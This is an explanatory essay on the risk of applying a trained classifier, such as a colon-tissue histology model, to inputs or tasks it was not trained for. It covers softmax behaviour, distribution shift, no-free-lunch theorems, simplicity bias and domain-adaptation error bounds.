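# General learning algorithms and the risk of using a classifier on a task it was not designed for

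## What a classifier is and what it leaves out

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A spam filter has two classes, spam and not spam, and a program that reads handwritten digits has ten. Developers build a classifier by running a learning algorithm on examples labeled with the right answers, rather than by writing the rules by hand. The algorithm turns the examples into a model, which is a fixed function that takes an input and returns a class. The same algorithm will produce a model whether the examples are X-rays, satellite photographs or tables of flight delays.

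Each of these models fits only the data that went into it. It will still accept any input of the right format, though, and it always returns an answer. Nothing inside the model records what it is for. So someone can use a classifier on a task its makers never had in mind, through a mix-up or because the model was to hand, and no error message will appear. (A task, here, is the question that the output should answer, together with the decision that rests on it.)

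A classifier for colon tissue is a good example because its task is narrow and its data are public. Almost every patient with bowel cancer has tissue stored as thin slices on glass, stained pink and purple to make its structures visible under a microscope. In *Predicting survival from colorectal cancer histology slides using deep learning*, Kather, Krisam and colleagues (2019) trained a model to sort small square patches of these slides by tissue type. They outlined areas of a single tissue type by hand on 86 slides from Heidelberg and Mannheim and cut out 100,000 patches, each 224 by 224 pixels and about a tenth of a millimetre across. Each patch belonged to one of nine classes: fat, background, debris, lymphocytes (a kind of immune cell), mucus, smooth muscle, normal colon lining, stroma (the supporting tissue around a tumour) and cancer.

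The model classified 98.7% of patches correctly when the test patches came from the same collection as the training patches, and 94.3% when they came from 25 other patients. Its mistakes were understandable, since it mostly confused muscle with stroma, which are both fibrous, and lymphocytes with debris, which often occur together.

### How an image becomes an answer

The model receives a patch as an array of numbers. A colour image has three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, so a patch of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers in a fixed order. The model receives no other information to show that they came from a microscope, a slide or a colon. *MedMNIST v2* (2021), a collection of medical images for comparing learning algorithms, includes the same colon patches shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, or 2,352 numbers each, with the same nine classes.

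The rest is arithmetic. The model multiplies the numbers by weights (the quantities that training adjusts), adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear step, and repeats this through a stack of layers until one score per class remains. A score can be any number, positive or negative. A last formula, softmax, then turns the scores into figures between 0 and 1:

softmax(xᵢ) = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ))

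Here xᵢ is the score for class i, and n is the number of classes. Suppose there are only three classes and a patch scores 2.0 for tumour, 0.5 for stroma and −1.0 for muscle. The exponentials are about 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37, and their sum is about 9.41. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.79 for tumour, 0.18 for stroma and 0.04 for muscle, so the model labels the patch "tumour". Apart from rounding, the three figures add up to 1, as they must for any scores, because the formula divides each exponential by the total.

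The classifier has no output for "none of these". The 0.79 only compares tumour with stroma and muscle, so it does not mean "79% sure that this is tumour". Subtracting 10 from all three scores gives −8.0, −9.5 and −11.0 but leaves the softmax figures unchanged, because every exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels. An input that matches every class badly can therefore get the same output as one that matches tumour well. *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (2021) explains that softmax measures how likely a known class is relative to the other known classes, so a network with a softmax output picks the best match for an unfamiliar input instead of rejecting it. With nine classes, the top figure is always at least one ninth.

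*Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a paper on radio signals, replaces softmax with a sigmoid for cases where unlisted classes may appear. A sigmoid squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1 independently of the others. The scores 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0 then become 0.88, 0.62 and 0.27, while −8.0, −9.5 and −11.0 all come out below 0.001, so a threshold can reject that input. This helps only if unfamiliar inputs get low scores, and ordinary training does little to ensure this. Kardan and Stanley (2016), in *Fitted Learning*, point out that conventional networks separate classes well but fail to confine each class to the region where its examples lie, so an input far from all the examples can still be assigned to a class.

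A photograph of a street, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, is also an array of 150,528 numbers. The colon model multiplies and adds as before, softmax makes the nine scores sum to 1, and the model labels the street as one of its nine classes, perhaps mucus or tumour. The "background" class is not a category for unrelated images, since the model learned it from slide patches like the rest. Kather and colleagues read the softmax figures as a measure of mixture, so that a patch might bear a 30% resemblance to stroma and a 70% resemblance to tumour. That is sensible for a patch in which the two tissues meet, but the same figures would mean nothing for a street. Smith (2020), in *Comments on Sejnowski's "The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence"*, makes the general point that most of the arrays a network can accept will never occur in the problem it was built for,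 and that the network will classify them anyway.

### The algorithm, the model and the input format

Three things are easy to run together here, and the risk comes from how they combine.

Kather and colleagues used a general learning algorithm rather than inventing one for colon tissue. They took VGG19, a network already trained on ImageNet (a large database of labelled images), replaced its last layer with one that had nine outputs, and trained the whole network further on their patches. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) applied the same few training recipes to eleven collections, including colon tissue, butterflies, playing cards, satellite images and yoga poses.

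The model is specific because training on the colon patches set its weights to values that separate nine tissues from one another. It has no output for a butterfly. It doesn't contain the names of the tissues either. It produces nine numbers in a fixed order, and the user needs a separate list, written by a person, to know which one stands for tumour.

*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) defines a neural network as a function from a set of inputs to a set of outputs. For an image classifier, the input set in practice includes every array of the right shape, and the training examples are a tiny part of it. An array's shape reveals little about what the image shows. *MedMNIST v2*, for example, shrinks chest X-rays to the same 28 by 28 grid as the colon patches. The X-rays have one brightness value per pixel and the colon patches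 have three colour values, but a programmer can make the X-rays match by copying each brightness value three times.

A colon model's specificity would do no harm if the model simply failed to run on other images, but it gives an answer for any image of the right size. The learning algorithm is so general, and has worked on so many kinds of images, that people have good reason to expect "this kind of AI" to work on theirs. But they have downloaded only one model trained with that algorithm, such as the one Kather and colleagues put online for anyone to use.

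### Four mismatches between training and use

The simplest change is a new population or setting. The tissue is still colon and the classes are the same, but the patients, the laboratory or the scanner differ. Statisticians call this a distribution shift, meaning that the probabilities of different inputs and labels differ between training and use. Stains are an obvious source. *Multi-Channel Auto-Encoders and a Novel Dataset for Learning Domain Invariant Representations* (2021) compares the German patches, full of dark purples and reds, with slides of the same type of tissue from a hospital in Nantong, China, which are mostly bright pink and blue-purple. Kather and colleagues had already found a smaller version of the problem in their own images, where subtle differences in the red and blue hues biased the classification until they standardised the colours.

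A second possibility is that the input is of the right kind but its true class is missing from the model's list. *STARC-9* (Subramanian, Jeyaraj and colleagues, 2025) sorts colon tissue from Stanford into nine classes of its own, one of which is blood. The German list has no class for blood, so a model trained on the German data must give a patch of blood some other label.

In practice a missing class and a new setting often occur together, which makes it hard to tell how much each one lowered a score. Subramanian and colleagues report that models trained on the German patches scored 79.59% on 18,000 Stanford patches, well below the 94.3% that Kather and colleagues had measured in Germany. The change of hospital may not explain the whole drop, because 2,000 of the Stanford patches show blood. If these counted towards the score, a model with no class for blood could not have scored above 88.9%,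 however well it handled Stanford's stains. Models trained on patches of stomach cancer did better on the same test, at 85.9%, even though it was the German patches that came from the same organ as Stanford's.

A classifier may also receive an input from another domain. A domain is the kind of input a model trained on, such as stained slides of colon tissue. The street photograph falls outside that domain, and so does a chest X-ray. Yang and colleagues give the case of a pathology classifier that receives chest X-rays because somebody mislabelled the data. They cite no actual incident, but the mistake is an ordinary one in a hospital that stores both kinds of image. Gawlikowski and colleagues, who use the example of a cat-and-dog network that receives a picture of a bird, stress that such an input is a valid sample from a different task or domain, so a search for noise or a broken sensor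 would find nothing. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes the edge of a domain like this one as "obvious to a human but invisible to the supervised loss", the loss being the measure of error that training reduces. Every training patch came from a stained slide, so recognising stained slides never helped the model to tell muscle from stroma. Methods for flagging inputs from other domains exist, but they also make errors.

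In the last kind of mismatch, the inputs stay the same but the decision changes. Kather and colleagues made this change carefully. They combined the model's outputs for five of the nine tissues into a "deep stroma score" and asked whether it predicted how long patients lived. The model's 94.3% accuracy measured only whether patches got the right tissue name, so they had to test the score separately. They set its cut-offs on 500 patients and tested it on 409 others, where patients with high scores died at about 1.6 times the rate of the rest after allowing for cancer stage, sex and age. They still wanted a study that followed new patients forward in time before any clinic relied on the score.

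In another of their checks, the model's tumour output had almost no correlation (0.069) with tumour purity, the share of cancer cells in a sample, although the two might be expected to rise together. The samples were frozen sections of varying quality, so the change of task may not fully explain the result, but the model's success at identifying tumour patches clearly did not carry over to measuring purity. Inspecting the images could not have revealed this problem in advance, because a slide looks the same whichever task the model is used for.

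### How the problem entered AI safety

Statisticians and machine learning researchers had studied distribution shift for years before it joined the AI safety agenda in June 2016. That month, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed it among five practical research problems about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the Google research blog post announcing the paper, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative. Distribution shift, however, was already causing failures that some of the group had seen, in which speech recognisers trained on clean recordings failed on noisy ones while reporting high confidence. They also worried that a medical classifier could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody would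 flag the case for a human to check.

Amodei and colleagues considered a model that is trained on one distribution, p₀, and used on another, p*. They wanted it to perform well on p* most of the time and to signal when it was performing badly, so that it could take a cautious action or request human input. New hospitals, missing classes and foreign domains all fit this scheme. Reusing tissue scores to predict survival fits it less well, since the slides can follow the same distribution as before. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, still listed robustness and monitoring among its four open problems.

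The 2016 paper also describes most machine learning systems as resting on an "extremely brittle implicit contract" that assures good performance only if the training and test distributions are identical, a condition that is rare in practice and hard to check. Physical components usually come with a better guarantee. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, note that engineers build a part to work within a certain range, such as a temperature range, and that simple sensors can tell when conditions leave it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that engineers can validate aircraft and cars to an extremely low chance of failure but have no comparable guarantee for machine learning.

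It is hard to say what measurement would show that an image is outside the range a colon classifier was designed for. Software can confirm that an image measures 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, but a street photograph can pass that check too. Safety engineers write down the conditions under which a system should operate (for automated vehicles, the operational design domain), but Ryan and McDermid doubt that a description in human terms matches the range in which a model works. Their example is street art on the side of a building, which a widely used object detector labelled a bus.

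## Why one learning algorithm works on unrelated kinds of data

Kather and colleagues built their colon classifier from a network that other researchers had designed for ordinary photographs. Such reuse is routine, and it can work because the problems people bring to learning algorithms are a small and unusual selection of all possible problems. The no free lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s onwards, show that no learning algorithm does well on every possible problem. People often cite them as a reason to design a separate algorithm for each kind of data, but the theorems do not rule out a single algorithm that does well on the problems people actually have.

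### The no free lunch theorems

Suppose only five images exist, each either shows a tumour or does not, and an algorithm receives the correct labels for three of them. There are four ways to label the other two. Whatever the algorithm answers, it will be right about both images in one case, right about only one image in two cases, and wrong about both in the remaining case. If all four cases are equally likely, its average score on those two images is 50%.

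Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, averaged over all possible labellings, every learning algorithm scores 50% on unseen inputs in a two-class problem. For any two algorithms, as many labellings favour the first as the second. The result applies even to cross-validation, which chooses the candidate algorithm that does best on held-back data, and "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the one that does worst. Averaged over all labellings, the two methods perform equally well.

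The proof of the no free lunch theorem counts only inputs that were absent from the training data, and it gives every labelling equal weight, which is a drastic assumption. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a sequence of one million 1s. Under equal weights, the next digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, because the first million digits carry no information about it. Wolpert (1995) also found that some algorithms have an advantage before any data arrive if errors are scored by their squared size rather than as right or wrong.

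The version of the no-free-lunch theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) assumes nothing about how likely each problem is. The lecture slides *The No-Free-Lunch Theorem* state it for two-class problems with infinitely many possible inputs. For any algorithm and any size of training set, there is a task that some function solves without error but on which the algorithm has at least a 1 in 7 chance of producing a model that gets more than an eighth of inputs wrong.

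The short proof of the no-free-lunch theorem uses a set of equally likely inputs twice the size of the training set, so training covers at most half of them. Averaged over all labellings, the algorithm gets half of the remaining inputs wrong, so its average overall error is at least a quarter. Some labelling must be at least as bad as the average, and for that labelling the error exceeds an eighth for at least one training set in seven. Hirata (2025) wrote a computer-checked version in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

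This second theorem guarantees that for every algorithm there is a task on which it fails, but not that anyone will ever encounter that task. Goldblum and colleagues reply that a learner does no harm by failing on problems nobody wants to solve.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) points out that many standard algorithms need a second input besides the data, a set of candidate functions that someone has chosen in advance. That choice is an inductive bias, an assumption about which patterns are worth looking for, and we can judge how well the algorithm does relative to it. This doesn't explain why much the same bias should suit data on both colon tissue and airline delays.

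### Compressible data

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are highly structured, that neural networks are biased towards structured functions, and that the two match well enough for one algorithm to work in many domains. They define structure using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs a given piece of data. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because one line of code can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can output it.

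Nearly all possible data look like a series of coin tosses. The chance that a random string of bits has a description at least k bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−k), so the chance of saving 20 bits or more is at most about one in 500,000. Giving every possible labelling equal weight therefore means assuming that the labels almost certainly have no pattern.

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but the size of a compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it gives an upper limit. Goldblum and colleagues used an ordinary compression program to reduce a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes. After they shuffled the data at random, the same program compressed it only to 836.7 megabytes. For a collection of speech recordings, the figures were 8.36 and 9.69 gigabytes, a proportionally smaller difference but still far beyond chance.

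A classifier depends on the labels being compressible once the inputs are known, and a trained model is one way to compress them. If a recipient already has the 100,000 colon patches, a sender can transmit their labels as a plain list. With nine classes, the list takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, per label, or roughly 40 kilobytes in total. If the recipient also has the model, the sender can use short codes for the labels that the model rates as probable. A label to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is 0.34 bits at a probability of 0.79, 3.17 at one ninth, and 6.6 at 0.01. With a good model, most labels get very short codes and a few get long ones.

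The sender has to pay for the model as well. Goldblum and colleagues put the two costs together:

K(Y|X)/n ≤ CE/ln 2 + (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c)/n

The left side is the complexity of the labels Y given the inputs X, divided by the number of examples n. CE is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the correct labels, and dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits. K(p) is the size of the compressed model, and c is a small constant. As n grows, the model's size is divided among more labels, so any model that beats guessing will eventually save space.

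A network with millions of weights would take up far more than 40 kilobytes if stored in full. Goldblum and colleagues therefore trained networks whose weights all depended on a few hundred or a few thousand adjustable numbers, then rounded those numbers. They compressed the labels of two standard photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, to well below the size of a plain list, even counting the model and the unpacking code. They did the same with small networks for the labels of most of the tables they tried.

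The inequality also implies a no free lunch theorem. Random labels almost always lack any pattern that would make them compressible, so whichever algorithm one uses, no classifier of limited size can do much better than guessing on a large enough set of them.

### The bias towards simple functions

Compressible data helps only if networks tend to settle on simple functions. Goldblum and colleagues tested this tendency in language models, where it is easy to measure. They had GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, assign probabilities to number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas. The probability fell exponentially as the formula grew longer.

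They then looked for the same bias in the smaller GPT-2 before training, when its weights are still random. They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary digits from each version of the model and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest repeating block that could produce it. Purely random sequences averaged 98.36, untrained GPT-2 about 98.00, and the trained versions between 46 and 61. With so many samples, the gap between untrained GPT-2 and pure randomness is very unlikely to be chance, but it is small. On this measure, nearly all of the preference for simple sequences came from training on text.

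In the most direct test for classifiers, Goldblum and colleagues took public tables of data, including records of clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into a small greyscale image. Each numerical column became one pixel, each categorical column became a set of pixels that were either on or off, and zeros filled the leftover space. They then trained a small convolutional network, a type designed for vision, to predict each row's class from its image.

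A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image. This suits photographs, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and a cat can appear anywhere in the picture. It makes little sense for a table, where a flight's departure time might be next to its airline code only because of the column order. The networks still did well on rows they had not trained on. Their error was also close to a mathematical upper limit calculated mainly from how far each trained network could be compressed, which is evidence that simplicity, rather than anything specific to images, explains most of their success. The results, given as a plot without a table of error rates, show that vision networks can learn from tables but don't show that they are the best method for them.

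Each network in this experiment trained on labelled rows from the same table it was later tested on. The network design came from computer vision, but none of the weights were learned from images.

A single learner can also handle both small and large datasets. Goldblum and colleagues added together the outputs of a small network and a large one, with a penalty for relying on the large one, instead of following the usual advice to match the size of the network to the size of the dataset. The combination scored 93.9% on CIFAR-10, where the large network alone scored 72.0%, and 81.1% on the much bigger ImageNet, where the small network alone scored 69.8%. On CIFAR-100, however, it scored 72.0%, about three points below the small network alone.

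### What the simplicity argument does not show

It is harder to explain why simple functions should be the right ones. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8, and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible values at 0.

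Most people would say 0, because the function seems to return its input. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, keeping only the remainder after division by 19, fits the observations equally well and gives 9. Straight lines are a small family, so three points would be unlikely to fit one by luck, but the same is true of the cubics. There are 361 lines here, and there are also 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The second family looks contrived, but the formal argument for small families applies to both.

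The line is shorter to write down, and in that sense simpler, only in some notations. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that any encoding that makes a function short can be exchanged for one that makes it long. Classical learning theory has theorems about the size and flexibility of a whole family of functions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking the simplicity of an individual function to its accuracy on new data. Compression-based limits on error, like those Goldblum and colleagues used for the tables, are informative only when the functions that fit the data happen to be compressible. In their view, calling the preference for simple functions Occam's razor presents a substantial assumption about the data as a familiar principle of method.

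Past success cannot fully justify the assumption either. Learning from experience which bias to use is another learning problem, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to it, because every possible next problem is consistent with the problems already solved, however many there are. They do not dispute that simple structure helps, but they ask Goldblum and colleagues "low complexity relative to what, and why".

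Their own answer is to measure a program's length for someone who can already use all existing software and data. They consider an ideal predictor that averages over every possible program, giving more weight to shorter ones. They prove that another predictor can beat it substantially only if that predictor's code already contains extra information about the data. No computer could run the ideal predictor, and the evidence that present AI systems approximate it is preliminary, so for now it serves as a standard of comparison.

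In practice, one kind of network still learns well from a wide range of the datasets people collect. This is an empirical observation, and Goldblum and colleagues accept that they cannot be sure it will hold for all datasets and models. They also distinguish between a learner that does badly on a learning problem and a trained model that does badly on inputs from outside its training distribution. Their argument is about learners, so it helps explain why the same network could learn to classify either colon tissue or chest X-rays, but it gives no reason to expect weights fitted to colon tissue to work on chest X-rays.

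### Learners that are themselves the product of training

In two later experiments, systems with frozen weights handle data quite unlike anything they were trained on, which seems at first to undermine that distinction.

In *Generalization Can Emerge in Tabular Foundation Models From a Single Table*, Ma, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to fill in missing columns. At each step they picked one column of a table as the target and some of the others as inputs, gave the network some complete rows, and had it predict the target for the rest. At test time the network received labelled rows from a new table in the same way, with no change to its weights. Ma and colleagues trained each network on a single table, whereas earlier systems of this type had learned from millions of artificial tables or large collections of real ones.

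One of these tables was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a row for each image and a column for each pixel. The network trained on it predicted house prices in California well. For a broader test, Ma and colleagues trained 88 networks, each on a different table, and tried them all on 107 others. They scored the 72 classification tables by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best network averaged 0.916 and the worst 0.668. The best had trained on a table of colleges with only 7,063 rows, and it performed almost as well as a random forest, a standard method for tables.

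The number of columns in a network's training table mattered far more than the table's domain. Ma and colleagues sorted the tables by hand into domains such as medicine, finance and physics, and networks did no better on new tables from their own domain than on others. A network trained on a table of airline flights with 539,383 rows but only 8 columns averaged 0.794, while one trained on a medical table with 2,126 rows and 36 columns averaged 0.913.

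The likely reason is that each choice of which column to predict, and which columns to predict it from, is a separate training task, and the number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of columns. When Ma and colleagues limited training to five such tasks, the networks did barely better than guessing, but with tens of thousands they did well. An ability to find relationships between columns, rather than any knowledge of digits, apparently carried over from digits to house prices.

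The domain may still matter for the best results. *RAD-TFM* (Peroni, Le and Sheinin, 2026) gave existing table models further training on artificial tables that resembled real ones from a chosen domain and were difficult for the models. This raised scores on six collections of test tables, by up to 10.8 percentage points over the strongest alternative. The gain came from the whole procedure, so it is unclear how much of it was due to matching the domain.

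Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner (2026), in *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning*, trained a system called TAIL only on image classification tasks and then tested it on text and sound. For each task, TAIL receives a few labelled examples along with the inputs to classify. An existing network, called an encoder, first converts every input into a list of numbers. TAIL then moves these numbers to random positions and gives each class a random code. Because the positions and codes change with each task, TAIL cannot rely on them having a fixed meaning and has to work from how the examples resemble one another.

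The text task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, and the audio task was to sort music into five genres. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with five labelled examples per class and with one.

| Method | Reviews, five examples | Reviews, one example | Music, five examples | Music, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAIL | 89.6 | 84.9 | 55.3 | 40.6 |
| ProtoHead | 88.9 | 83.9 | 54.7 | 39.1 |
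| Linear classifier | 89.3 | 85.3 | 38.0 | 29.6 |
| GPICL | 50.9 | 50.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

GPICL, an earlier system also trained on images, did no better than chance, so TAIL's result is an advance for systems of this kind. But ProtoHead, a much simpler method, comes within about 1.5 points of TAIL in every column, and the linear classifier is about as accurate as TAIL on reviews, though not on music. ProtoHead compares a new input with the labelled examples of each class and involves no training on images. All four methods use the same encoders, and those for text and sound had already been trained on large amounts of text and speech. The part of TAIL that learns from examples was trained only on images, but much of the accuracy evidently came from the encoders.

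Training on one broad type of data did not guarantee that TAIL would do well on new data of that type. Its weakest result was on chest X-rays, although its training had included other medical images. With five examples for each of five classes, it scored 23.7%, where guessing gives 20%. On blood cells it scored 85.0%.

### Where the new task comes in

Both systems are learning algorithms, even though their weights stayed frozen during the tests. In the notation of Woerner and colleagues, an ordinary classifier computes f(x) from the input x alone, while TAIL computes g(S, x), where S is a set of labelled examples of the task at hand. TAIL classifies birds when S contains photographs of birds, and film reviews when S contains film reviews. The same frozen network therefore yields a different model for each set of examples.

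The colon classifier is the function f that training produced from the labelled examples S, and it no longer has access to S. A chest X-ray arrives without labels or any other information about the new task, so the classifier has nothing to learn from. A hospital that wanted to classify chest X-rays could collect labelled X-rays and train the same original network on them, with good reason to hope for success. If it sent the X-rays to the colon model instead, it would not benefit from the algorithm's generality.

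Even TAIL becomes an ordinary classifier once someone gives it a fixed set of examples. It always answers with one of the labels in those examples, so if they cover nine colon tissues, it would label a street photograph as one of those tissues. Woerner and colleagues warn that people may use such an adaptable system in inappropriate contexts or trust it beyond what the tests support. They call for evaluation in each domain before anyone relies on it.

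## What training guarantees and where the guarantee stops

Learning theory guarantees that a trained model's error in use will probably be close to its error in training if the training examples and the inputs in use are drawn independently from the same distribution. This holds whatever the subject, so it applies to models of colon tissue and of flight delays alike. If the inputs in use come from a different distribution, the guarantee puts no limit on the error.

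In what follows, the source is the distribution that supplied the training examples, and the target is the distribution the model meets in use.

### The guarantee for inputs from the source

Goldblum and colleagues use one of the simplest versions of the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

Here h is the trained model and n is the number of training examples. R(h) is the true error, the probability that the model misclassifies a new input from the source, and R̂(h) is the training error, the fraction of the n examples it misclassifies. P(h) is a weight chosen for the model before the data are seen, and the weights of all possible models must sum to at most 1. δ is the accepted risk that the training sample is so unrepresentative that the inequality fails.

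A natural way to set the weights is by the model's length. A model that takes b bits to write down in some code fixed in advance gets the weight 2^(−b), so ln 1/P(h) is b × ln 2. Suppose a model takes 1,000 bits and has a training error of 1% on 50,000 examples, and δ is 0.05. Then ln 1/P(h) is about 693.1 and ln 1/δ is about 3.0. Their sum divided by 100,000 is 0.00696, and the square root of that is 0.083. Adding this to the training error shows, with 95% confidence, that the true error is at most about 9.3%.

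Four times as many examples would halve the added 8.3 points. A model of 100,000 bits would add 83 points, making the guarantee nearly useless at this sample size. Testing a finished model on 50,000 fresh examples gives a much tighter guarantee. Because there is only one candidate, its weight can be 1, and the added term shrinks to about 0.55 points.

The proof starts with a single model h, chosen before seeing the data. Each example is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability R(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the share of wrong answers in n tosses falls short of R(h) by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this chance equal to δ × P(h) and solving for t gives the square root in the formula. Since the weights P(h) add up to no more than 1, the chance that at least one model breaks its limit is at most δ. The limit therefore also holds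 for whichever model training picks after seeing the data.

The coin-toss step fails if the inputs come from a distribution other than the source. The tosses all came from the source, so their average settles near the source error. The target error is the bias of a second coin that has not been tossed, and collecting more source examples only gives a more exact estimate for the first. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) writes the target error as the source error plus a term for the change in distribution. Classical theory controls the gap between training error and source error but doesn't cover that added term.

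Independence can also fail within a single dataset. The 100,000 colon patches that Kather and colleagues used came from only 86 slides, and patches from one slide share a patient and a stain. As evidence about new patients, they are closer to 86 independent samples than to 100,000. With n = 86, the added term would be 13 percentage points even for a single model fixed in advance.

### When the source and the target are related

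To say anything about the target, one needs some way to compare it with the source. The best-known comparison is a bound that Ben-David and collaborators published in 2010 for two-class problems, such as tumour or no tumour:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The distance d depends on the set of classifiers the learner can choose from. For any two of these classifiers, we can measure how often they disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The distance d is twice the largest difference between those two rates across all pairs. Disagreement matters because two classifiers can agree on every source input but disagree on many target inputs. At least one of them then makes many errors on the target inputs, and there is no way to tell which from the source data.

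The last term, λ, is the sum of the best shared classifier's source error and target error. This classifier, h*, is the single classifier for which that sum is smallest.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Whenever h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target.
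2. By the definition of d, they disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source.
3. Whenever they disagree on a source input, one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* making up λ.

Suppose a tumour classifier moves to a second hospital with similar slides. Its source error is 2%, half the distance between the two slide distributions is 5%, and the best shared classifier would get 1% wrong at the first hospital and 2% at the second. The target error is then at most 2 + 5 + (1 + 2) = 10%.

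Now suppose the new inputs are street photographs. If the learner's set of classifiers is flexible enough to include two that agree on every slide but disagree on every photograph, half the distance is 100%. With the other terms unchanged, the bound is 105%. Even if the source error and the shared classifier's error were both zero, the bound would be 100%, which is the highest error any classifier can have. So the bound doesn't show whether the classifier will do well or badly on the photographs.

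Estimating this distance requires no target labels. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes how to do it by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Half the distance is 1 minus the sum of that classifier's two error rates. If the best it can do is mistake 48% of source inputs for target inputs and 47% of target inputs for source inputs, half the distance is 5%. If it makes no mistakes, half the distance is 100%. A more flexible set of classifiers detects more differences, so the distance between the same two hospitals can be small for a simple learner but large for a neural network.

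The estimate also has a margin of error, which can be large. The margin depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane are a very simple set, with a VC dimension of 3. Even for them, with 50,000 unlabelled inputs from each hospital and 95% confidence, Redko and colleagues' formula adds about 15 percentage points, which would raise the 10% above to 25%. Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that computing such distances can be intractable even for simple sets of classifiers.

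### The term nobody can see

The bigger difficulty is λ, which in general nobody can estimate without target labels. A small distance does not make up for a large λ. Suppose inputs are numbered positions along a line, and a classifier can only cut the line at one point and label everything on one side "tumour". The source inputs are at the even positions and are all tumours, while the target inputs are at the odd positions and are all healthy. Any cut gives almost all neighbouring positions the same label, so the distance is close to zero. But the classifier that labels every position "tumour" is right about every source input and wrong about every target input.

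In this example, the same rule (even means tumour, odd means healthy) labels both sets. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the labelling rule does not. Redko and colleagues list several impossibility results for this setting, so adaptation can be impossible even when the rule is guaranteed to stay the same.

A popular remedy is to train a network on features in which the two domains look alike. Zhao warns that this can reduce the distance while increasing λ, because the differences between domains may carry information about the labels. Stavropoulos similarly notes that giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target can increase λ by any amount, while the developer would see only the improvement in the visible terms.

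Stavropoulos removes one weakness of the older bound. The usual approach is to fit the source as well as possible, and the bound then counts source error once on its own and, in effect, again inside λ. Stavropoulos instead looks for a classifier h whose rate of disagreement with each candidate f on target inputs is at most f's source error plus a small amount. This holds when f is the best shared classifier, so adding that classifier's own target error shows that the target error of h is at most λ plus the same small amount.

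Checking the condition requires only labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. The small amount depends on how far apart the domains are. If the gap were still 5% for the new classifier, the limit in the hospital example would fall from 10% to 8%. For street photographs, the limit could still reach 100%. The limit also still includes λ, because no method can avoid it in the worst case.

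### Why no learner can cover inputs the source never contains

Zhao gives a short proof that no algorithm, however clever, can do better with unfamiliar inputs in general.

Suppose a certain kind of input never occurs in the source but makes up a share q of the target. Two possible targets, A and B, contain the same inputs and have the same labels for everything that also occurs in the source. Their labels for the new inputs are opposite, so whatever is a tumour in A is healthy in B.

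Suppose two target tasks share the same source data and the same inputs, but have opposite yes-or-no labels on every input that the source doesn't cover. Let q be the share of target inputs that are new in this sense. A learner trained only on the source data produces the same model in both cases, and on every new input that model is right for one target and wrong for the other. Its error rates from new inputs therefore add up to q across the two targets, so at least one of them is q/2 or more. This means no learner can guarantee an error below 15% if 30% of the target inputs are new, or below 50% if all of them are.

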